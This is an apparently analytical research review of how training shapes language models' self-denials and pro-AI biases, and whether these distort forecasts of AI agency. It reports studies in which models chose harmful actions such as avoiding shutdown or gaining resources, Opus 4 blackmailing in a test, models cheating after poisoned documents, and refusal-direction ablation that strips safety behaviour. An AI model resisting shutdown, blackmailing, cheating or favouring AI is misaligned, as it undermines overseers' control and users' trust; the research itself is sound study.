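|---|---|---|
| The model treats itself as typical of AI | AI systems, especially those like the model | Vanishes if the model denies only feelings and goals; remains if it also plays down its abilities |
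| AI agency counts as unsafe content | Alarming or mind-related questions about AI | Should vanish for ordinary tasks; may remain for dangerous acts |
| The model keeps to a modest character | Bold predictions on any subject | Remains |
| "Agency" means feelings | Questions that use words like "agency" or "will" | Vanishes |

The entry for unsafe content needs some care because a model may treat even a purely behavioural question, such as "Will an AI system copy itself to another company's servers by 2029?", as a dangerous subject. A question about an AI system finishing a tax audit avoids this problem. In a related check, Kim and colleagues replaced mental attributes such as feelings with physical or functional ones such as durability, and found no significant shift away from safety. But durability isn't a form of agency, so this result doesn't show how a model handles questions about long,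 independent projects.

If a model's forecasts are still too low when questions ask about behaviour in plain terms, the most likely causes from training are a belief that other AI systems share the weaknesses it attributes to itself, or a modest character. Questions about fusion and batteries can help distinguish the two, because only a modest character should lower those forecasts too. If rewording removes the error, analysts can still get usable numbers from the model, but they should distrust its prose about how "agentic" AI will be.

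### Stories about AI that escapes control

Pretraining exposes a model to a lot of text about AI, including fiction about machines that escape human control and technical arguments that real ones might. The AI in these texts makes long plans and carries them out against opposition, which is an extreme form of behavioural agency. If these texts affect a model's forecasts of AI agency, they should make the forecasts higher. A model that names loss of control as the main danger of AI may be drawing on the same material.

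Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, warned early that such text could make models misbehave and called for experiments. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, then trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI they learned from. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

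The researchers then addressed each model as an AI assistant and gave it situations where it had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one. The harmful choice usually had some appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table gives the share of harmful choices before post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
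|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The models received identical post-training and a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. In situations that the documents covered, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Text about AI can therefore have effects that survive post-training, at least in small models.

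Tice and colleagues describe their test as a measure of how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. This makes it closer to a forecast than most tests of this kind, but it covers good and bad conduct rather than agency. An AI system that runs a data centre honestly for a month is as agentic as one that does so while deceiving its owners. Stories about well-behaved AI could therefore make a model expect safer systems without making it expect less agentic ones. Researchers could test agency forecasts directly by comparing two models from this experiment, one trained on ordinary text and one trained on text with most discussion of AI removed. However, the filter removed news about AI along with the fiction, so a lower forecast from the second model might partly reflect missing information.

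Larger models may be less susceptible. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the effect in a model similar to its o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI and a third on neither. All three then received training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, but no safety training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In realistic conversations, neither of the copies trained on documents behaved consistently better than the other, and both behaved at least as well as the third. When acting as agents, all three scored about the same on average. The further reasoning training influenced their behaviour more than the documents did.

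Anthropic has had better results. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of the blackmail by its Opus 4 model, in a test with a fictional scenario, to internet text that portrays AI as evil. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI improved behaviour even in tests very unlike the stories. The two companies used different documents, which may explain their different results. OpenAI says that other kinds of text might generalise better than the fictional scenarios it used.

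A broader objection is that post-training outweighs anything a model reads beforehand. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that Claude behaves much more like the assistant Anthropic trained than like science-fiction robots. The essay also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made it cheat more often on a hard task. Post-training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the effect.

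If that is right, trained denials should influence forecasts more than stories do, which supports the view that these denials make models underrate how agentic future AI will be. But according to the essay, training on long, difficult tasks will probably become a larger part of post-training. That training would reward a model for acting independently and could weaken any habit of describing AI as passive.

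The balance between denials and stories may also change after a developer releases a model. In a forum post about the same experiments, Tice and colleagues report that further fine-tuning on harmless data partly undid post-training and moved their models back towards their earlier rates of harmful choices. If forecasts follow the same pattern, a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own economic reports could unintentionally weaken the trained denials and give the stories more influence over the model's predictions about AI.

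## Experiments that weaken or reverse the trained denials

If trained denials make a model rate AI lower, weakening the denials should make it rate AI higher. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, published two papers in 2026 that come close to testing this. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* appeared in March, and a longer paper with an additional experiment followed in July. Both cover Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, three open-weight models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters.

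The two papers contain good evidence that when a model attributes more (or less) of a mind to itself, it does the same for other non-humans. They contain much weaker evidence that ordinary models underrate AI, and neither paper measures forecasts about future AI.

### What the researchers asked and what they changed

Kim and colleagues started from a psychological questionnaire about how readily people see minds in things that aren't human. Respondents rate, for instance, the extent to which a car has free will, a cheetah experiences emotions or the wind has intentions, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). The researchers added three questions about whether chatbots have minds of their own, intentions and emotions, and the same three about humans.

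Five more questions were about whether the model is conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it has a soul. The question about agency defined an agent as something with "belief-like and desire-like states that causally explain action". This is close to List's definition of an intentional agent, so the question is more relevant to behavioural agency than the one about souls. But a model that has learned to reject the word "desire" may still answer "no".

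The researchers put each question to each model 100 times per condition because a model's answer can change from one run to the next. Two of the researchers had also asked 500 US residents the questions about non-human things in an online survey in May and June 2023.

The researchers then compared each model with altered versions of itself. Both alterations change the model's internal activity while it is answering, but not its stored parameters. In safety ablation, the researchers removed the direction in this activity linked to refusing harmful requests. This raised the share of requests in a standard test that the models answered harmfully from under 10% to over 75%. The researchers treat the altered model as a stand-in for one without safety training.

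Steering appears only in the July paper. The researchers took example answers in which a chatbot either claims or denies being conscious, found the direction that separates the claims from the denials, and added it to the model's activity.

### How the ratings changed

The table gives the July averages across the three models. The rating for the model itself is the average of its five answers about itself, including its rating of its own agency.

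| What the model rated | Unmodified model | After safety ablation | With steering | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Its own agency | 2.78 | 5.80 | 7.21 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things (ocean, wind, trees) | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

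Both alterations significantly raised every rating except the one for humans, and steering raised the ratings about twice as much as ablation did. Some of that difference arose because Kim and colleagues chose the steering strength partly by how much it raised a model's ratings of its own consciousness, and accepted only settings that raised them by at least two points. The rise in self-ratings is therefore not an independent finding. The changes in the ratings of chatbots, animals and the ocean are more informative, because the researchers didn't select for them.

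Of the five self-ratings, the one for agency rose most after ablation. Gemma-2-9B's rating of its own agency went from 0.05 to 3.37, while its rating of its own consciousness went only from 0.00 to 0.15. This suggests that ablation can greatly weaken a model's denial of agency while leaving its denial of consciousness mostly intact. However, the difference depends on the format of the question. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* reports that ablation raised this model's consciousness rating by about 2 points when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but by only 0.2 when it didn't. The agency rating rose by 3.1 either way.

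The models' ratings of themselves and of chatbots didn't differ significantly in any condition, which fits the idea that a model applies its view of itself to AI in general. But steering raised the rating for natural things, such as mountains, by 4.73 points, about as much as the rating for chatbots, which rose by 4.54. If a model were generalising from itself to whatever most resembles it, the rating for chatbots should have risen much more than the rating for natural things.

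Kim and colleagues suggest an "AI-centric bias", arguing that both alterations pushed chatbots and technology furthest above human ratings, but their own averages don't support this. After ablation, natural things were 1.97 points above the human average, compared with 1.82 for chatbots and 1.80 for technology. With steering, technology was furthest above, but natural things were still further above than chatbots. The pattern looks more like a general change in how the models treat non-human minds.

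### Unmodified models don't clearly underrate AI

Kim and colleagues' claim that safety training suppresses mind attribution rests on comparing a model with an altered copy of itself, so a lower rating from the original model doesn't show that its rating is too low. The unmodified models gave technology almost the same average rating as the human respondents did, and gave chatbots a slightly lower one. Only their rating for animals fell outside the margin of error of the human average.

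The discussion sections are written less carefully than the results. The July paper states that the models systematically attribute less mind to chatbots and technology than people do, but its averages show no clear shortfall for either. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* reports in its results that the unmodified models attribute less mind to technology than people do, but states the opposite in its discussion.

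The averages also conceal a large disagreement between the models. These are the July ratings for chatbots, which people rated at 2.57:

| Model | Unmodified | After safety ablation | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.65 | 6.41 | 7.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.75 | 4.54 | 6.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 2.16 | 7.04 |

Even with its safety training intact, Llama attributed more than twice as much mind to chatbots as people did, while the two Gemma models attributed much less than people did. The pooled figure closely matches people's because these differences largely cancel out when averaged. The shortfall for animals comes entirely from the Gemma models, since Llama rated animals at 6.23 and people rated them at 6.25.

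Ablation can reduce an error in one model and create or enlarge one in another. It moved Gemma-2-9B's chatbot rating closer to the human average, from 1.74 points below to 0.41 below. It overcorrected Gemma-2-2B, whose rating ended up almost 2 points above the human average. Llama's rating was already above the human average, and ablation raised it further.

Steering made all three models far overshoot the human ratings. On average, their ratings of chatbots rose from 0.16 points below the human rating to 4.38 above it, and their ratings of technology rose from a near-exact match to 4.96 above. The technology questions cover cars and television sets as well as robots and computers, so the steered models attributed almost as much mind to ordinary machines as to humans.

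The overshoot appears in the answers about the supernatural, where the facts aren't in doubt. The researchers asked about ghosts, astrology, werewolves and 10 other things, and scored each answer from 0 (it definitely doesn't exist) to 3 (it definitely does). The average rose from 1.20 in the unmodified models to 1.63 after ablation and 2.11 with steering. The score for vampires rose most, from 0.84 in the unmodified models, close to "probably does not exist", to about 2.1 with steering, just past "probably does exist".

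Steering moved the models' answers about machines far away from people's, but the same steering made their answers on other subjects more like people's. Kim and colleagues also used 95 questions on religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, and placed the answers on a scale from −1 to +1. When asked whether there is life after death, the unmodified models averaged −0.73, the steered models +0.53 and Americans +0.61.

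Removing a model's denials to correct its forecasts may change them without making them more accurate. Suppose an unmodified model predicts that AI will complete tasks of up to 100 hours by some date, and a copy steered to weaken its denials predicts 300 hours. The difference shows that steering affects forecasts, but not which forecast is better. If the outcome is 120 hours, the unmodified model was 20 hours too low and the steered copy was 180 hours too high.

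Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. The 500 respondents belonged to an opt-in panel and answered in the spring of 2023, when most people had little experience of chatbots. No measurement settles how much mind a chatbot has, so a model's agreement with these people shows only that its view is typical. With forecasts of behaviour, events eventually show which ones were correct.

### What else the alterations may have changed

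Safety ablation removes much more than a model's habit of denying feelings. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, the researchers found the direction to remove by comparing 260 harmful requests with 260 harmless ones. About 89% of the harmful requests concerned malicious use, such as cyberattacks or weapons, and only six treated the AI as having any human-like quality. The experiment therefore interfered with refusal, and the ratings of minds also changed.

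The paper concludes that training against malicious use suppressed mind attribution as an unintended side effect, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The researchers took the 260 requests from public test sets, so the requests don't show which examples Meta and Google used in training. Either company may also have trained its models directly to deny having feelings, and those denials may have come to share a direction with refusals. The low ratings would support the argument about self-effacing training only if they came from teaching models to deny minds, rather than from teaching them to refuse crimes.

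The altered models may also just be more likely to give high numbers. The unmodified models' ratings ranged over more than 5 points, from 1.88 for technology to 7.00 for humans. With steering, the category averages ranged over only 0.72 points, from 6.82 to 7.54. If the steered models tended to answer "about 7" to any question of this form, the results would look much the same, and the rating for humans would hardly change because it was already 7. Gemma-2-9B, the only model that had rated humans well above 7, rated them lower with steering (6.84, down from 7.72). This explanation fits ablation less well, because the ratings after ablation still had a range of almost 4 points.

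Asking the altered models questions with obvious answers would help. If a steered model also gives a 7 when asked to what extent a television can digest food, its 7 for a television's emotions means very little. The researchers wrote questions about the physical properties of the same things, such as a robot's durability, but used them to analyse the models' internal activity.

The unmodified models may also have a biased answering style. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models tasks based on legal texts and varied only the wording of the questions. When he replaced a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", with a yes-or-no question, the number of answers equivalent to the second label rose by 31% to 203% in English. The models mostly favoured "no" even when he asked whether they *disagreed*, so that "no" meant agreement. Two of the five,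 Llama-3.1-8B and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, were close relatives of the models in the experiments on mind attribution.

A tendency to answer "no" could lower a model's rating of a car's free will. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same models gave humans a 7 on questions with the same wording. Braun also tested forced choices rather than ratings from 0 to 10, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

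Answers to the General Social Survey give some evidence that steering did more than make the model agree with statements. Several of the survey's statements are pessimistic, such as "I hardly ever expect things to go my way", and the researchers scored them in reverse. A model that agreed with everything would have sounded more pessimistic on those statements, but the researchers report that steering moved answers in a positive direction overall.

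A change of character might explain the survey answers better. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default Assistant character to a single direction in its internal activity, and reports that deliberate prompting or certain kinds of conversation can move the model away from that character. The denials that the researchers used to build their steering direction include sentences like "As a large language model I am not sentient", which is typical Assistant speech. Adding the opposite direction may therefore have moved the models away from the Assistant character as a whole and towards a more human one.

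Some of the survey questions make sense only for a human character, including one about how often the respondent attended religious services at age 11 or 12. Keeling, one of the researchers, similarly said in an interview for Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* that human-like answers are no great surprise if you push a model hard enough into a human's point of view. But a human character doesn't explain the overshoot, because real people rate technology below 2.

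### Reasoning and internal geometry

Ablation had no significant effect on any of the four tests Kim and colleagues used to measure general knowledge and reasoning, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what people believe and want. In a typical theory-of-mind puzzle, one character moves some grapes while another privately lies about where they are. The lack of an effect suggests that ablation didn't simply break the models, since that should have made their reasoning worse.

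Steering lowered accuracy on the test with the grapes by 6.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 40.5%. This drop was statistically significant, but the main text of the paper doesn't mention it. The steered models' general reasoning score fell by 2.1 points, which wasn't significant, but the researchers had again selected for stability by choosing the strongest steering that kept this score within 4 points of the original. Reasoning scores are therefore good evidence that ablation left the models competent, but weaker evidence that steering did.

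The researchers also looked for a mechanism by comparing Llama-3-8B before and after post-training. They represented three behaviors as directions in the model's internal activity: refusing harmful requests, attributing minds to non-human things, and reasoning about people's minds. They then measured the angles between the directions. Two directions are unrelated at 90° and opposite at 180°.

| Directions compared | Before post-training | After post-training |
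|---|---|---|
| Refusal and mind attribution | 100° | 110° |
| Refusal and claims of consciousness | 94° | 100° |
| Refusal and reasoning about people's minds | 86° | 86° |

Post-training moved the attribution of minds and claims of consciousness somewhat further from refusal, but it did not move reasoning about people's minds. Kim and colleagues found no significant shift for physical properties of the same robots and animals, so the change seems specific to mental properties.

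This is the only part of the work that examines a model from before post-training, so it is the most direct evidence that post-training caused anything. But an angle of 110° is much closer to 90° (unrelated) than to 180° (opposite). Post-training also includes far more than safety training, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training. Llama is also the model that attributed far more mind to chatbots than people did, so a model can evidently represent mind attribution as slightly unsafe and still do a lot of it. The geometry alone is therefore a poor guide to a model's answers, and it would be an even worse guide to its predictions.

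### From ratings of minds to forecasts

No question in either paper is about a future system, and almost none is about behaviour. The closest is about the extent to which chatbots have intentions, which the researchers explain as "preferences and plans". The check with physical properties doesn't help much either, because durability isn't a form of agency.

It is also unclear whether steering changes a model's view of chatbots by changing its view of itself, or changes each view separately. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this, and say that a proper test would need to control for other effects of safety training. If a model's view of itself drives its other judgements, teaching it to describe itself differently could change its forecasts; otherwise, the forecasts could stay the same.

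A further problem is that all three models date from 2024, are tiny by current standards, and were trained before the latest changes in how companies want models to talk about themselves. Nell Watson, an AI researcher who wasn't involved in the work, told Live Science that the most advanced models may be "tuned quite differently", although she thinks the underlying principle applies widely. The researchers mention that the effects vary between releases. When they began, suppressing claims of consciousness also harmed models' reasoning about other people's minds, and this changed with each new release.

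If the effect exists in current models, more targeted training data could be an alternative to steering. According to Live Science, the researchers suggest data that would discourage a model from claiming consciousness while rewarding it for recognising minds in animals. A developer could apply the same idea to forecasts by training a model to deny having feelings and also to describe accurately what AI agents can do. If this worked, it would avoid the overshoot that comes with steering.

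### Training models to claim or deny feelings

Altering a model's internal activity is a blunt method. Developers produce denials through training, and Ishikawa and colleagues used training to reverse them. They wrote 100 questions in ten categories, including self-preservation, fear of death, resistance to change and independence. One question was "Do you want to continue existing?" and another asked whether it is essential to do certain things on one's own. They trained models on 90 of the questions.

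Each model learned from its own answers, without examples to imitate. It wrote several answers to a question, and an unaltered copy of the same model scored them from 0 to 10 by how strongly they suggested will, feelings or awareness. Training then made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers trained five small models this way: three sizes of Qwen3, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

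They also trained a twin of each model with the scores reversed, so that it learned to show as little sign of inner life as possible in its answers. When asked whether it felt anxious that its existence would end, one Qwen3 model said that it did and reflected on mortality. Its twin answered that, as an AI, it had no consciousness, emotions or sense of self. The twins are especially relevant because researchers deliberately trained them in self-effacement, and the argument about forecasts starts from that kind of training.

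The researchers trained each pair five times from different random starting points and compared the twins on standard tests. The differences below are in percentage points. A positive figure means the model trained to express feelings scored higher, or showed the behavior more often, than the twin trained to deny them.

| Base model | Accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions | Accuracy when the text doesn't give the answer | Committing to a clear answer | Changing an answer when challenged |
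|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | −1.89 | −1.62 | +1.69 | −0.38 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | −0.54 | −0.82 | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | −0.56 | −0.38 | +0.54 | +0.25 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | −1.40 | −3.58 | +0.61 | +1.58 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.87 | −0.87 | +1.95 | +2.92 |

In all five pairs, the twin that denied feelings was slightly better at avoiding popular misconceptions. It was also better at questions about people when the text gave too little information to answer and the right response was to say so. It did slightly worse when the text contained the answer. It was also less likely to give a clear answer to general-knowledge questions, most of which included a user's opinion.

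Forecasting always involves missing information, so this suggests that self-effacing training could affect forecasts by making a model more hesitant in general. That would fit the modest-character pathway better than a specific low opinion of AI.

But the differences are small, mostly under two percentage points. Ishikawa and colleagues compared the twins only with each other, because they found that further training of any kind tended to lower a model's scores. This comparison avoids that problem, but it leaves unclear whether learning to deny feelings made one twin more cautious or learning to express them made the other less so. The tests also included no questions about other AI systems or the future. Giving both twins forecasting questions would be an easy next step, since the researchers have already described how to produce such pairs.

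The effect of the training also depended on the base model. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the Gemma and Llama models that expressed feelings changed their answers more often than their twins did, most clearly for Llama. The three Qwen pairs differed no more than chance would produce. The smallest Qwen model lost about 1.7 points on an instruction-following test, while the larger models lost almost nothing. Kim and colleagues tested no Qwen models, and their Llama and Gemma models already gave widely different answers about how much mind a chatbot has. Any effect of trained denials on forecasts could vary just as much, so a researcher who finds it in one model family would need to test for it in others.

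## Evidence that models favour AI

Like trained denials, a tendency to favour AI could bias a model's forecasts about AI. Several studies find this tendency in models, some by comparing models' estimates with recorded facts instead of with other opinions. The most thorough is *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026). Its revised version covers 11 models, seven open-weight and four closed (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3).

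### How often models recommend AI

The researchers wrote 100 requests for a list of five recommendations, such as "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" A quarter were about investments, and the rest about study, careers and startups. None of the requests mentioned AI, but 75.18% of the 1,100 lists the models gave did. When AI appeared on a list, its average position was 1.23, so it was usually first. It was on about 99% of the lists about study and startups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

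Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias because there is no correct figure to compare it with. AI may be one of the five best things to study in 2026, and nobody knows what share of good lists would include it. The wording of the requests also matters, because every one asked for the top, best or most promising options at present. The researchers cite an anonymous paper under review, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, as finding that such wording makes models recommend AI more often, but that paper doesn't appear to be public yet.

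The counting rule was also broad. An idea for AI bookkeeping software would count as a recommendation of AI, and 10 of the 25 requests about startups asked for software ideas.

Prominence doesn't even imply approval. An earlier version of the paper used the internal activity of 12 open-weight models to compare "Artificial Intelligence" with 13 other academic fields. On average, AI was the field closest to phrases like "The leading academic discipline", but also to phrases like "The most disappointing academic discipline".

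### Salaries and graduates

Salaries provide a better test because the models' estimates can be checked against records. The researchers used applications from fiscal years 2023 to 2025 for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs by year, occupation code, state, industry and official wage level. Each model saw the job title, occupation, location and industry, and estimated the yearly salary.

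The models overestimated salaries by 11.03% on average for AI jobs and 3.51% for other jobs. The difference, 7.52 percentage points, is the measure of bias. It was positive for all 11 models. Without DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose difference was 18.9 points, the average falls to about 6.4.

AI jobs might still differ from their matches in some way that the records don't show. To check, the researchers took 495 matched pairs and swapped the titles, so that each model estimated the salary for the same job details with an AI title and with a non-AI title. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.17%. The AI jobs in these pairs did pay slightly more, and after allowing for that difference, the excess was 7.32%. The researchers swapped whole titles, so the effect may come partly from the seniority or specialism a title suggests rather than from the word "AI".

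It is also uncertain whether the models overestimated actual pay. The paper's appendix describes the recorded salary as the "prevailing wage", which in the American visa system is a going rate for an occupation and area. Employers must pay at least that much. If they exceed it more often for AI jobs, a model that correctly predicts actual pay will seem to overestimate AI salaries. Elsewhere the paper refers to the "reported wage", so it isn't clear how serious this problem is.

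The researchers found a similar bias in estimates of how many people complete AI degrees and other awards. They matched 304 yearly records of AI programmes at American colleges with 304 records of other computing programmes, from 2022 to 2024. The models saw a description of the programme and college and the number of awards in the previous year. About a third of the programmes had no graduates at all in the year in question, which makes an ordinary percentage error impossible to calculate, so the researchers added one to both numbers:

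ratio = (estimated completions + 1) / (actual completions + 1)

The ratio compares predicted with actual graduates after adding one to each, so a prediction of five when there are three gives 6/4, or 1.5. After adjustment for the previous year's completions, this ratio was 28.47% higher for AI programmes than for the matched ones (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). New programmes account for a good part of this difference. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the difference was 14.57%, and the interval only just excluded zero. When each year was analysed separately, only 2024 showed a statistically significant effect.

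The table compares the models on all three measures. The last two columns show how much more each model overestimated AI cases than matched non-AI cases.

| Model | Lists that include AI | Salaries (percentage points) | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 86% | 5.8 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 4.6 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | 5.9 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81% | 5.6 | 7% |
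| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 8.0 | 92% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 73% | 8.8 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | 8.1 | 9% |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 57% | 5.0 | 23% |

The results look more like several separate tendencies than a general bias towards AI, because the models that ranked high on one measure did not consistently rank high on the others. Gemma recommended AI most often but overestimated AI salaries less than most. Grok was third on salaries and next to last on completions. The rank correlations between the measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, all lie between about −0.3 and 0.2. A model that overrates AI salaries may therefore not overrate how independently AI will act. However, eleven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and many of the completion estimates are imprecise.

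### Text written by models

Models also prefer text written by models. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries. For each item, they had one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, without being told who had written which. The researchers showed each pair in both orders.

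Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the published data. On average, the models chose the model-written text for about 78% of products, 61% of abstracts and 63% of films, where 50% would mean no preference. Individual models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36% of the time.

In a typical run, about 40% of the choices depended on the order of the two descriptions and not on their text. Showing both orders stops this from favouring either side, but it also pushes the shares towards 50%, so the real preference may be stronger than it appears.

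Żatuchin found no clear sign that individual models prefer their own writing. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the chooser's habits, and the margin of error included zero. The design would almost certainly have detected a five-point preference. The models do seem to prefer a similar style, which could be because it is familiar. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models used as judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A preference for predictable text doesn't imply any view about what AI systems can do.

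Labels can also lead models to favour some AI models over others. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from more capable models. Anthropic's Claude Code also scored answers labelled Claude Opus 3 above those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers.

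Bias towards a model's own developer can also affect its predictions. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user mentioned a possible investment in Anthropic than when the user mentioned one in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Favouring a company is different from favouring AI, but a test that names only one developer could easily fail to distinguish the two.

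### Algorithms and human experts

Favouritism can also depend on whether a model gives an opinion or makes a choice. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100. The 27 tasks ranged from diagnosing a disease to recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

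For six of the tasks, the researchers then showed each model ten past predictions by the expert and ten by the algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on one of them. The expert was the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that always chose the better predictor would have chosen each equally often. The models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and gave no clear preference in the remaining trials. When both predictors were algorithms with neutral names, the models showed no consistent preference, so the human and algorithm labels probably caused the imbalance.

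The ratings look somewhat like self-effacement, particularly since the models trusted the algorithm even less when the prompt called it an "LLM agent". But people also tend to say they distrust algorithms. The models' ratings broadly followed those of human respondents in an earlier study, so the models could have learned this distrust from human writing.

The pattern had changed by January 2026, when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average gap in trust had nearly vanished, and the newer models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict. They were also much better at betting on the more accurate predictor. Their bets still favoured algorithms somewhat, but the preference fell just short of statistical significance.

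The 2024 results show that a model can express distrust of algorithms and still choose them. A researcher who asks only for opinions could therefore conclude that a model is biased against AI when its choices are biased in favour of it. The later results are a reason to recheck any such finding on current models.

### What might cause the favouritism

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes that could reinforce one another, but they didn't test any of them. The simplest is enthusiastic training text, which often associates AI with growth, innovation and high pay. This fits the salary and completion results well. A model trained on many articles about highly paid AI engineers may guess high, even if the typical AI job pays only a little more than a comparable job outside AI. The researchers add that the enthusiasm could grow as text written by models enters the training data of later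 ones. If enthusiastic text is the cause, models should already overrate AI before post-training and should also overrate other fashionable technologies, but the study tested neither prediction.

A second possible cause is that post-training teaches a model that it is an AI, and the model might then favour AI as people often favour groups they belong to. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the phrase "as an AI language model" is almost absent from pretraining text but common in post-training data. In one collection of training instructions, it appears roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). If identifying as an AI causes favouritism, the favouritism should therefore grow during post-training. Models often deny having goals or feelings on the grounds that they are AIs, so a single sentence could teach a model both to identify with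 AI and to play down its own mind.

There is little evidence for the identity explanation so far. The preference for model-written text doesn't depend much on whether the text is the model's own. In the salary and completion experiments, the instructions described the model as a "salary estimation assistant" and a "numerical forecasting system", and the bias still appeared. That weakens the idea that the model must be reminded it is an AI assistant for the bias to appear, although a short instruction wouldn't erase an identity built up over months of training.

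Training models on people's preferences between answers could also contribute, because people may prefer recommendations that sound ambitious and up to date. The closest public evidence concerns brands. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) followed three open models through training and compared their answers to requests that began "Can you recommend" or "Name". The recommending wording shifted answers towards particular brands, and the shift grew during preference tuning, the stage when a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Recommendations of AI might develop in the same way, but the study didn't test that.

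Models may acquire some of their tendency to please before post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) ranked suggestions by how strongly they swayed a model's answer, and found that the ranking was much the same before and after post-training. Post-training mainly changed how far the suggestions moved the answers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) similarly found that most of the internal components responsible for agreeing with a user were present before post-training. Post-training then strengthened the components that carry the user's stated opinion.

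But training models to please users would not obviously raise their salary estimates for AI jobs in particular. The prompt contained no opinion to agree with, and the model had to answer with a single number. If the training made models more encouraging in general, it would raise the estimates for the matched jobs just as much. Training to please is still a reasonable explanation for the recommendations, but training text that is enthusiastic about AI better explains the errors in the salary estimates.

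### A very powerful tool

None of these studies measures a forecast of independent action. The following table shows what the models favoured in each case.

| Study | What the models judged | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Trabelsi and colleagues, recommendations | Options for study, work, investment and startups | The worth of AI as a field |
| Trabelsi and colleagues, salaries | Jobs that people do | The pay of people who work on AI |
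| Trabelsi and colleagues, completions | Computing programmes | The popularity of AI as a subject |
| Laurito and colleagues | Descriptions of products, papers and films | The output of AI |
| Bo and colleagues, bets | Past predictions by an expert and an algorithm | The reliability of algorithms |

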